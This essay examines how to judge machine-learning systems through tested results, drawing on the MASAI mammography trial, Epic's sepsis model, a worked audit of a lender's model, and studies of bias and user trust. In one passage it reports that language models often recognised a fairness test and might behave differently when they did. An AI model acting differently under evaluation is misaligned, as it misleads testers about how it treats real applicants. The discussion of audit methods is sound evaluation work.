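Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and the other simulated whole populations linked by travel, and the two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. Agreement between learned models can be much weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same error from the same records. In the pneumonia project, a set of rules and a logistic regression model both learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

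The second premise, that the model is reliable, may be true for borrowers as a whole but false for every group of them. The lender with seasonal workers, for example, gave everyone who had missed a payment the same risk estimate, which was right on average but too low for people on steady wages and too high for seasonal workers. Whether the model counts as reliable depends on which borrowers we consider together, and reliabilism does not settle that choice. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

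The third premise assumes that the officer simply adopts the model's estimate. But people combine a system's advice with their own judgment, and the result may be much less accurate than the system alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial in which doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that wants to know how good its diagnoses will be therefore has to test the doctors and the system together.

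Even if all three premises hold, the argument justifies only a belief about the applicant's risk. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* treats moral justification as a separate matter. A lender might correctly believe that people from a certain neighbourhood default more often, but it could still be wrong to refuse them loans because of where they live.

### A trial with 100,000 women

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested doctors and an AI system together in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the AI system first gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read images scored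 10.

In the study that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...*, the radiologists could see the risk score as they worked. For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to look at the images first and switch on the marks at the end. They were also supposed to recall the riskiest 1% of women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then had the standard reading. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, so the results include the effects of such failures.

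It takes time to find out which cancers a screening programme has missed. The main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the final results:

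| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 76 more cancers, and had almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence for the procedure, and nobody had to understand how the system calculated its scores to obtain it.

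The trial aimed to show that AI support would not make interval cancers more than 20% more common. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI procedure therefore passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report citing The Lancet, nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as a finding. Apparently even experts can misread test results, since a breast radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women...* (2026) does the same.

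The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly identical. Some of the 65 extra cases may be due to chance, some may be cancers that the standard procedure would have found at the next screening, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. If all 65 were harmless, finding them would alone have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9%.

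Hernström and colleagues give some reason to think that most of the extra cancers mattered. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and the AI group did not have more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are least likely to be dangerous. Still, Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless cancers. The next round of screening should help settle the question, because if AI led radiologists to find cancers earlier, they should find fewer in the same women next time.

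The trial also took place in only one country, with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not collect data on ethnicity. The radiologists knew when they were using AI, which may have affected how carefully they read the images. The trial does not show how well the system would do alone, because at least one radiologist read every image. A trial of 900 people with diabetes that Sánchez cites is a better example of a system working alone. No specialist checked the AI system's decisions, and it found 87.2% of the cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people who did not have it.

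The marks on the images in the MASAI trial are a simple kind of local explanation, so the trial is not evidence against explanations. The marks showed radiologists where to look, but not why a spot was suspicious. The trial did not include a version without them, so nobody knows how much they contributed.

Lenders cannot easily produce evidence as good as the MASAI trial's. The MASAI researchers followed up the women who had been sent home with a clear result, and so learned about many of the missed cancers. To learn as much about its own mistakes, a lender would have to lend to some applicants its model rates as too risky, and accept the losses.

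### Why not use the model that explains?

Peng (2017) responded to Norvig's talk a few weeks later in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, on the blog Simply Statistics. He accepted that people's explanations of their own decisions are unreliable. But he asked why, if a second model can explain the first one's decisions, we shouldn't use the second model to make them, especially if it is only slightly less accurate. Rudin's objection to explanations calculated afterwards is similar.

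Peng is clearly right if the second model reproduces every decision, but a model can explain decisions without being able to make them. LIME, for instance, fits a new weighted sum around each case, and it needs the original model's outputs to do this. Ten thousand of these sums, each accurate for one applicant and very similar applicants, don't form a model that the lender could use for the next applicant.

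Some readable models fall in between, agreeing with the original most of the time. Suppose a lender compares its neural network with a points table on 10,000 past borrowers, and the two disagree about 500 of them. If the network was right about 300 of these and the table about 200, switching to the table would mean 100 more mistakes. The lender might reasonably accept that in return for decisions that applicants can check. If the table was right more often, the lender would have no reason to keep the network. Either way, the lender has to compare the results before it can answer Peng's question.

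Peng also objected to treating machines like people because we have ways of holding people accountable. With a machine, it is unclear whether to blame the company that sold it, the developers who wrote the code or the data scientists who built the model. Neither a record of results nor an explanation solves this problem. Somebody has to decide in advance who will answer for the system's mistakes, and a record then at least shows how many it made.

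His last complaint was that, on Norvig's view, we learn nothing from machine-learning models about the data or the processes behind it. This matters more for repairing a system than for deciding whether to use it. A hospital can decide not to rely on a model because its error rate is high, but doctors may have to look inside the model to find out why it fails. They may also learn something about medicine, as when Caruana's group noticed that patients with a history of chest pain were surviving pneumonia unusually often.

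### The individual and the average

A lender could prove that its model makes fewer mistakes than any loan officer. A woman it refused could still object that the model's overall record does not establish whether the decision about her was right. The objection is stronger when a mistake does serious harm. A face-recognition system that identifies the right suspect 999 times out of 1,000 has an excellent record, but its one mistake could put an innocent person in prison.

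Explaining the model does not avoid the problem entirely. The points table shows the applicant that she got four points, but four points means a 60% risk because about 60% of past borrowers with four points defaulted. Any prediction about her has to use evidence from other cases, whether or not she can read the model.

The lender could give her a more relevant average, such as the model's accuracy for self-employed people with low incomes. But a group that resembles her more closely contains fewer people, which makes the figure less certain. The first lender had only 50 self-employed borrowers across all incomes.

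Explanations have an advantage over test results when a decision rests on a mistake about the applicant. If the bank wrongly recorded a missed payment, even a detailed record of the model's accuracy will not reveal the error. The applicant can spot it only if she learns that the lender counted missed payments against her. Good overall results therefore cannot replace telling people what information a decision used, whether or not the law requires it.

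### When conditions change

A record of past results is useful only if future cases resemble the past ones. Sánchez cites a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when independent researchers tested it. Its AUC was only 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that a medical model's opacity is a problem insofar as it may keep people from ensuring that the model works in new settings or from combining the model well with doctors' judgment.

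Understanding a model doesn't guarantee that it will keep working either. Someone who has memorised the points table knows what score it will give next year's applicants, but not whether a recession will make them default more often. An explanation can, however, suggest which changes would be dangerous. Doctors who read the pneumonia model, for example, can work out that its low risk estimate for asthma patients holds only while those patients go to intensive care.

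Those who rely on results can answer that a system needs testing for as long as it is in use. The MASAI trial's lead author, Kristina Lång, calls for caution and continuous monitoring when introducing AI in healthcare, in a statement from The Lancet that ecancer reproduces. But some results take years to arrive. The last women in the trial were screened in December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026. Loans can also take years to default. If a developer releases a new version every year, users will have long-term results only for versions it has already replaced.

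## How a user can test a system through its outputs

A clinic, lender or advice charity can learn a lot about a system from a few hundred cases, even though it cannot run a trial with 100,000 people. The tester only has to submit cases and see the decisions, and can do most of the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

Suppose an advice charity wants to know whether it should send its clients to the lender. It could follow these steps:

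| Step | Help the charity needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect cases with known answers that the developer has not seen | An organisation with records of finished loans |
| 2. Decide what counts as an error before seeing any results | Advice from a loan officer |
| 3. Compare the system with a trivial rule and with human decisions | The lender, to run the cases, and loan officers to judge the same files |
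| 4. Split the errors by type and by group | A statistician, if the groups are small or numerous |
| 5. Submit identical cases twice | The lender |
| 6. Change one detail at a time | The lender |
| 7. Keep checking after adoption | The lender, for repayment records and notice of updates, and a statistician to set the alarm level |

The charity should not send invented applications through the lender's public website, because that may break the law. It needs the lender to agree to run them separately.

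### Collecting cases and counting errors

Suppose that, for the test, a credit union, a lender owned by its members, supplies records of all 200 loans it made in one quarter three years ago, without names or addresses. Including every loan from that quarter stops anyone from picking the easy ones. The first lender's 20,000 past loans would be unsuitable because the model learned from them. The charity's clients would also be a poor sample because many people contact a debt adviser only once they are in trouble. Of the credit union's 200 borrowers, 180 repaid and 20 defaulted.

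The charity then defines an error as refusing someone who repaid or accepting someone who defaulted, and a default as three missed payments in a row. It also records which groups it will compare and what error rate it would accept. If it made these choices later, it could excuse a wrong refusal by deciding that a borrower who missed two payments had "nearly" defaulted.

The lender runs the 200 applications through its model, with these results:

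| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 177 | 7 | 184 |
| Model refuses | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The model made ten errors, a rate of 5%. Another 200 loans would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the charity should calculate a 95% interval. If many testers each drew a random sample and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. A good formula for small samples is the Wilson interval, where k is the number of errors and n the number of cases:

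(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

With k = 10 and n = 200, this gives 5.8% ± 3.1%, or 2.7% to 9.0% when calculated from the unrounded values. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) explains that the centre of the interval is the error rate you would get after adding about four imaginary cases, half of them errors.

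The simpler textbook formula leaves out this adjustment. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that if a system gets every case right, the textbook interval has zero width, which implies that the system is perfect. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval allows an error rate of up to 16%. In their simulations with 100 cases, textbook intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Common statistics software calculates the Wilson interval.

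Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. If the 200 loans had gone to only 50 people, the charity would have less evidence than 200 independent loans would provide, because someone who repays one loan is likely to repay the next. Anglin gives corrections for this, but most charities would need a statistician to apply them.

### Comparing the model with a simple rule and with people

Accepting everyone would have produced 20 errors on these loans, twice as many as the model made. If only 4% of the borrowers had defaulted, accepting everyone would have had an error rate of 4%, and a model with an error rate of 5% would have done worse. The charity could also compare the model with a slightly better rule, such as refusing anyone who has missed two payments in the past year.

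The credit union's loan officers accepted all 200 applicants, so they also made 20 errors. But comparing them with the model on this basis would be unfair, because the sample leaves out every bad loan they prevented by refusing an applicant. The charity should ask other experienced officers to judge the 200 files without knowing how the loans turned out.

Suppose these officers make 16 errors. The model is also wrong in six of those cases, which leaves ten cases where only the officers are wrong and four where only the model is. If the officers and the model were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The charity therefore has some evidence that the model is better, but not enough to rely on.

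### Which errors, and for whom

The model refused only 3 of the 180 people who repaid, but it accepted 7 of the 20 who defaulted. Because defaults are rare, the overall error rate of 5% hides how large a share of them the model missed. It caught 65% of the defaults, but with only 20 defaults the confidence interval is wide, from 43% to 82%. The lender will care most about the missed defaults, while the charity's clients will care about the three wrong refusals.

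Forty of the borrowers were self-employed, a group that hardly appears in the lender's training data:

| | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7.1% to 29.1% | 3 of 36 |
| Everyone else | 4 of 160 | 2.5% | 1.0% to 6.3% | 0 of 144 |

The two intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that the model does worse for self-employed people. Overlapping intervals would not have shown that the model treats both groups equally well. All three wrongly refused borrowers were self-employed, but three is a small number, so the charity should next repeat the test on more self-employed borrowers.

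The charity should not search through dozens of groups until one looks bad. If it compared 20 groups using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it would expect one false alarm even if the model treated everybody alike. A statistician can correct for this.

The overall error rate also depends on who is in the sample. One in five of these borrowers was self-employed. If only one in twenty of the lender's own applicants is self-employed, the expected error rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 2.5%, or about 3.1%.

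### Repeating a case and changing one detail

The lender's weighted sum always gives the same score for the same application, and it cannot discriminate by name because it doesn't use names as an input. But suppose the lender now has a language model read the whole application form and recommend a decision. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the charity first submits 100 applications twice without changing anything. If five decisions differ between the two runs, the charity should expect about five to differ by chance in any later comparison.

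It then submits the 100 applications in two versions, one with a name common among white people and one with a name common among black people. Suppose 12 decisions change, and in 11 of them the model refuses only the version with the black name. If names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The 12 changes could then follow 4,096 equally likely patterns, and in 13 of these at least 11 changes go against the black name. Doubling this to include equally uneven results against white names gives 26 patterns, so chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.6% of the time. This calculation is an exact McNemar test.

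The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If six decisions had changed in each direction, instability in the system would be the most likely explanation.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on four small language models, using 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had turned down. Each model received every application with the details of its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to ethnic minorities, and again with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. Three of the models refused applications significantly more often when given the actual neighbourhood. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of applications with the actual neighbourhood and 34.0% with the mostly white one.

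The fourth model, from the company Mistral, made nearly the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority neighbourhood, which would give the applicant more to fix before reapplying. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gaps. One weakness of the test is that the neighbourhood's relative income could also differ slightly between versions.

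By contrast, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no significant racial or gender difference in any of its 36 planned comparisons, after correction for their number. Five newer and mostly much larger models received 40,726 requests to judge job applications, credit files and emergency patients under names associated with different races and genders. Both studies' results can be true, because they used different models and different signals of race. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a study with 14.8 million prompts found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. A lender whose system passes a test with names should therefore still test it with neighbourhoods.

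Vohra and Ravikiran also show that a test's design can easily affect its result. When they showed the models applications side by side that differed only in race or only in a hobby, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually identified it as a fairness test, and some systems may behave differently when they recognise one. In rankings of applications of varying quality, being listed first mattered at least as much as any demographic difference. The charity should therefore submit the two versions separately, among other applications.

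Every application also has to appear under both names. In one side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran seemed to find a sizeable disadvantage for black applicants, but it almost vanished once they noticed that the black and white names had been attached to different applications. They also planted artificial biases in the results to find out how small a bias their method could detect. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

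The tester has to decide which details should not matter. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which tested models on 3,000 invented cases, lists the university someone attended as an irrelevant detail, but an employer might reasonably disagree. Changing details that should matter is also useful. If an applicant's debts fall by half and nothing else changes, her risk score should not rise.

The charity can run one-change tests without knowing the correct decision, so it can use them on the application of the woman with a score of 60%. But the tests show only whether a detail affects the decision, not whether it is correct, so a model that refused every applicant would pass all the tests for bias.

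### When the test finds no errors

If a system had a true error rate of 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test of 300 cases without errors is therefore compatible with a rate near 1%. In general, the highest plausible rate after n error-free cases is about 3/n.

It is very hard to prove by testing that a system rarely makes serious errors. To show that it makes a particular mistake fewer than once in 10,000 cases, a tester would need about 30,000 cases without one. A clinic could instead look for the mistake by choosing difficult cases. It would probably find a fault sooner, but it could not use the results to estimate how often the fault occurs in ordinary patients.

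### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals that rely on a developer's own figures can get a model that performs worse than reported, as the sepsis model with an AUC of 0.63 shows. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, had developed it with data from three health organisations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration, and that no formal system monitored its performance across sites.

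In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They counted a score of 6 or more out of 100 as an alert:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Missing a case of sepsis is much worse than checking a healthy patient, so a hospital has to decide how many needless checks it would accept to find one more case. Simply counting errors would treat both mistakes as equally bad and make having no alerts look better, with 2,552 errors instead of 7,837.

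Singh explained the gap between the two sets of results in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh thought Epic's definition was less useful, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

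Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic as adding that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The objection to the threshold is fair with regard to the number of alerts, though the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. It does not explain the low AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Identifying the 183 patients also took 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each patient.

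Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then showed that a model's measured performance depends heavily on which predictions a tester counts. On 77,582 stays at the same hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Some of the last drop may be due to the model having less information about each patient at that stage, but a warning is of little use to a doctor who is already treating the patient.

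The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

Epic released a new version in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that work had begun in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and that it had adopted an international definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had done so:

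| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss many more cases. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The threshold of 14 caught 60% of the other 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

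The old version was a weighted sum whose weights a person could read, while the new one combines many decision trees. Results improved even though the model became harder to explain. But the old version used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who read its weights might have suspected the problem before anyone tested it.

A hospital can test a model before letting it affect patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version of a sepsis model for almost six months at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, without showing the scores to clinicians. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.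 The overall figure was higher because two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Including many easy cases like these raises a model's AUC.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction models, not only the one for sepsis, did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, and that their results varied widely.

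### Checking after adoption

A model can become less accurate because its users, their records or the economy change, which researchers call drift. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, an analysis by the news site STAT found that the original sepsis model's predictive value fell significantly over time. Dutta and colleagues checked the new version every week and detected no such decline, though their test was short.

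Suppose 5% of the loans the lender's model approves normally end in default, and the lender reports on 200 finished loans every quarter. The charity would expect about ten defaults per quarter. Even if the true rate stays at 5%, about 2.4% of quarters will have 17 or more. If the charity treats 17 or more defaults as an alarm, it has a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in three years. But if the true rate rises to 8%, the chance of an alarm in any given quarter is still less than half. A statistician can design a better rule that combines several quarters.

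Defaults take time to appear, so the charity should also watch for earlier signs, such as a change in the average score or in the share of self-employed applicants. It can keep a private set of 50 applications and ask the lender to score them every month. If the score of an unchanged application moves, somebody has changed the model, and the charity should repeat its tests.

Using a system can also change the evidence used to test it. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may lead clinicians to order more antibiotics and blood tests. The study identified sepsis partly by these orders, so the model could appear more accurate because clinicians had acted on its alerts. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

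### The applicants a lender refuses

Researchers call the missing outcomes of refused applicants the selective labels problem. Suppose the lender accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those accepted default. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 refused applicants might have repaid, so the lender made between 40 and 240 wrong decisions. No analysis of the 800 loans can narrow that range without further assumptions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for applicants in general.

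The problem can get worse if the lender retrains the model on the people it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which this produces a model arbitrarily far from the one the lender would settle on if it could see everyone's outcomes.

Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes from accepted borrowers with similar records, a practice that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls reject inference. This works only if refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded details. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that decisions may depend on information missing from the records. For example, a loan officer might have refused an applicant because of something the applicant said in an interview. The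 paper's method calculates a range of possible results under stated assumptions instead of a single figure, and using it requires a statistician.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops another approach, which uses disagreements between loan officers. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to a strict officer and 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict officer accepts 700, of whom 35 default, and the lenient officer accepts 900, of whom 95 default. The lenient officer's 200 extra loans lead to 60 extra defaults, so the repayment rate among applicants only he would accept is about 70%. This calculation assumes that he would also accept everyone the strict officer accepts, and it can't be used to estimate repayment among applicants both would refuse.

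The most direct solution is for the lender to grant loans to a random sample of the applicants it refused. If it lent to 50 of the 200 and 30 repaid, it could estimate that 60% of its refusals were mistaken, with an interval from 46% to 72%. Only the lender can run this experiment. The credit union's records are a partial substitute. They include 16 people the lender's model would have refused, but nobody the credit union also refused.

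### Marking answers in words

A decision to refuse a loan is easy to compare with a repayment record. If the lender also uses a chatbot to answer questions or write refusal letters, the charity needs people to judge the chatbot's output, and they may disagree. Suppose two advisers each review the same 100 letters. Both mark eight letters as misleading, and each marks four more that the other considers acceptable. They agree on 92% of the letters, but Anglin recommends also measuring agreement on the positive cases, which here are the misleading letters. That agreement is 2 × 8 / (2 × 8 + 4 + 4), or 67%.

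Using another AI system to mark the answers saves time but does not remove the disagreement. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), two language models looked for bias in the same 3,822 answers. One found no bias in 49.8% of them, and the other found none in 55.9%. Such judges can be inconsistent even when the text is clean, according to the paper.

The charity can make the marking easier by asking narrower questions. Two advisers may never agree on whether a letter is "helpful", but they can check whether it gives the right amount of debt, names a reason that affected the decision, and tells the applicant how to appeal. To check the reason, they can alter that detail in the application and see whether the score changes.

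## Which information helps people tell good decisions from bad ones

A loan officer who has read about a system's training data, model or past results still has to decide whether to follow each recommendation. The information helps her if she then follows the system more often when it is right or less often when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in experiments, mostly with lay people online, and how much participants say they trust a system often doesn't match how they act on its recommendations.

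### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

A questionnaire can show that people trust a system more after reading an explanation, but not whether they should. To find that out, researchers have to know which recommendations are right and count how many of the right and wrong ones people accept.

Suppose loan officers judge 100 applications with advice from a system that is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. One group sees only the advice, and two other groups each see a different explanation as well (the figures are invented):

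| | Advice only | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All recommendations accepted | 74 | 87 | 74 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 77 | 86 |
| Share of accepted recommendations that were wrong | 13.5% | 17.2% | 5.4% |

Explanation A would probably do best in a questionnaire, since the officers who see it accept the most advice. It also leads to slightly more correct decisions, but only because the system is usually right. An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would make 80 correct decisions. Explanation B improves decisions the most, but the number of accepted recommendations stays at 74, so an experiment that only counted agreement would find no effect.

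A good measure is the gap between the officers' acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations. A gap of zero would mean that they could not tell good advice from bad. With advice only, officers accept 80% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. Explanation A reduces the gap to 15 points by increasing over-reliance, while explanation B widens it to 67.5 points.

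Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, compared how much people said they trusted a classifier with how they acted on its suggestions. The 286 participants each sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again with the classifier's suggestions. Some saw the four words that had most affected each suggestion highlighted, some saw random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. When the classifier was 97% accurate, people who saw no highlighting reported the most trust, averaging 3.0 compared with 2.7 in each of the other groups, but they were misled least often. They gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one in 6% of the cases where they could have done so, compared with 17% for people shown random words and 36% for people shown the words that had affected the suggestion.

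These percentages are uncertain because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only one chance to follow it when it was wrong. With about 32 people per version, the 36% is about eleven people and the 6% about two. Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call the measure ambiguous.

Self-reports of understanding can also mislead. The researchers trained another classifier on reversed labels, so that it was wrong 97% of the time. Participants rated it much less predictable than the accurate one, although they could have been right 97% of the time by always doing the opposite of what it suggested.

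### What people do with an accuracy figure

The simplest way to report a system's results is to say how often it is right. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether one person would want to see the other again after each of 40 real speed dates. After each guess, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Depending on their group, they read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, or read nothing about its accuracy. Each figure was the true accuracy of a different model, but all four models made the same predictions about these 40 dates.

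The stated accuracy affected both how often people switched to the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted it. Halfway through, participants learned that the model had predicted 80% of the dates so far correctly, and the stated accuracy then had a smaller effect. In a second experiment, some people learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time, and after that the stated accuracy made almost no difference. A third experiment confirmed that people's trust depended on the accuracy they had observed, whatever the stated accuracy. People also seemed to trust the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

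People therefore respond sensibly to test results when deciding how much to rely on a model in general. But an overall accuracy of 80% doesn't show which fifth of the predictions to reject. Error rates by group are more useful for that. In the charity's test, the lender's model did much worse for self-employed borrowers, so an officer who knew this could check their applications more carefully.

Yin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, in which people chose between pairs of imaginary models for predicting reoffending. Participants cared most about the size of the training data, who had made the algorithm and its stated accuracy. They considered whether the data was relevant or the model was transparent less often. A lender could publish impressive facts about its model's training data size, maker and accuracy without revealing any of the model's faults.

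### True facts about a discriminatory model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested the effect of "trust junk", a term they borrowed from earlier researchers for explanatory material that makes people trust a model without helping them assess it. They used records of 20,000 people who sat the American bar exam between 1991 and 1997 to build a model with a single rule, which was that Black men fail and everyone else passes.

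The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. Testers should always compare a model with a trivial rule like this. The two rules differ only for Black men, so more Black men must have passed than failed, by about 220 if both figures cover all 20,000 candidates. The model's predictions of failure were therefore wrong more often than right.

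The 83 participants each looked at eight candidates, with the model's prediction for each, and judged whether the candidate would pass. The information they received was all true, but the amount varied by group. Everyone saw the candidate's details and learned that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group of 28 received nothing else. A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third group, of 28, saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with others in the training data, and the three most similar past candidates with their exam results.

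| | Fewer facts (55 people) | All the facts (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of errors | 75.3% | 89.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (score) | 26.4 | 34.2 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Average trust scores rose from 16.8 with the fewest facts to 20.1 with the accuracy statistics and 25.3 with everything, though only the difference between the lowest and the highest is significant. People with the fewest facts rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 out of 7 on average, and the other two groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In their comments, 12 of the 28 people with the fewest facts mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the rule.

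Correll and colleagues chose the facts carefully. They displayed grades and test scores that the model ignored, which suggested that it used them. They left out how much each input mattered and any test of the link between race and the predictions. For the three similar candidates, they showed the actual results instead of the model's predictions. Many Black men had passed, so their actual results helped hide that the model predicted all of them would fail.

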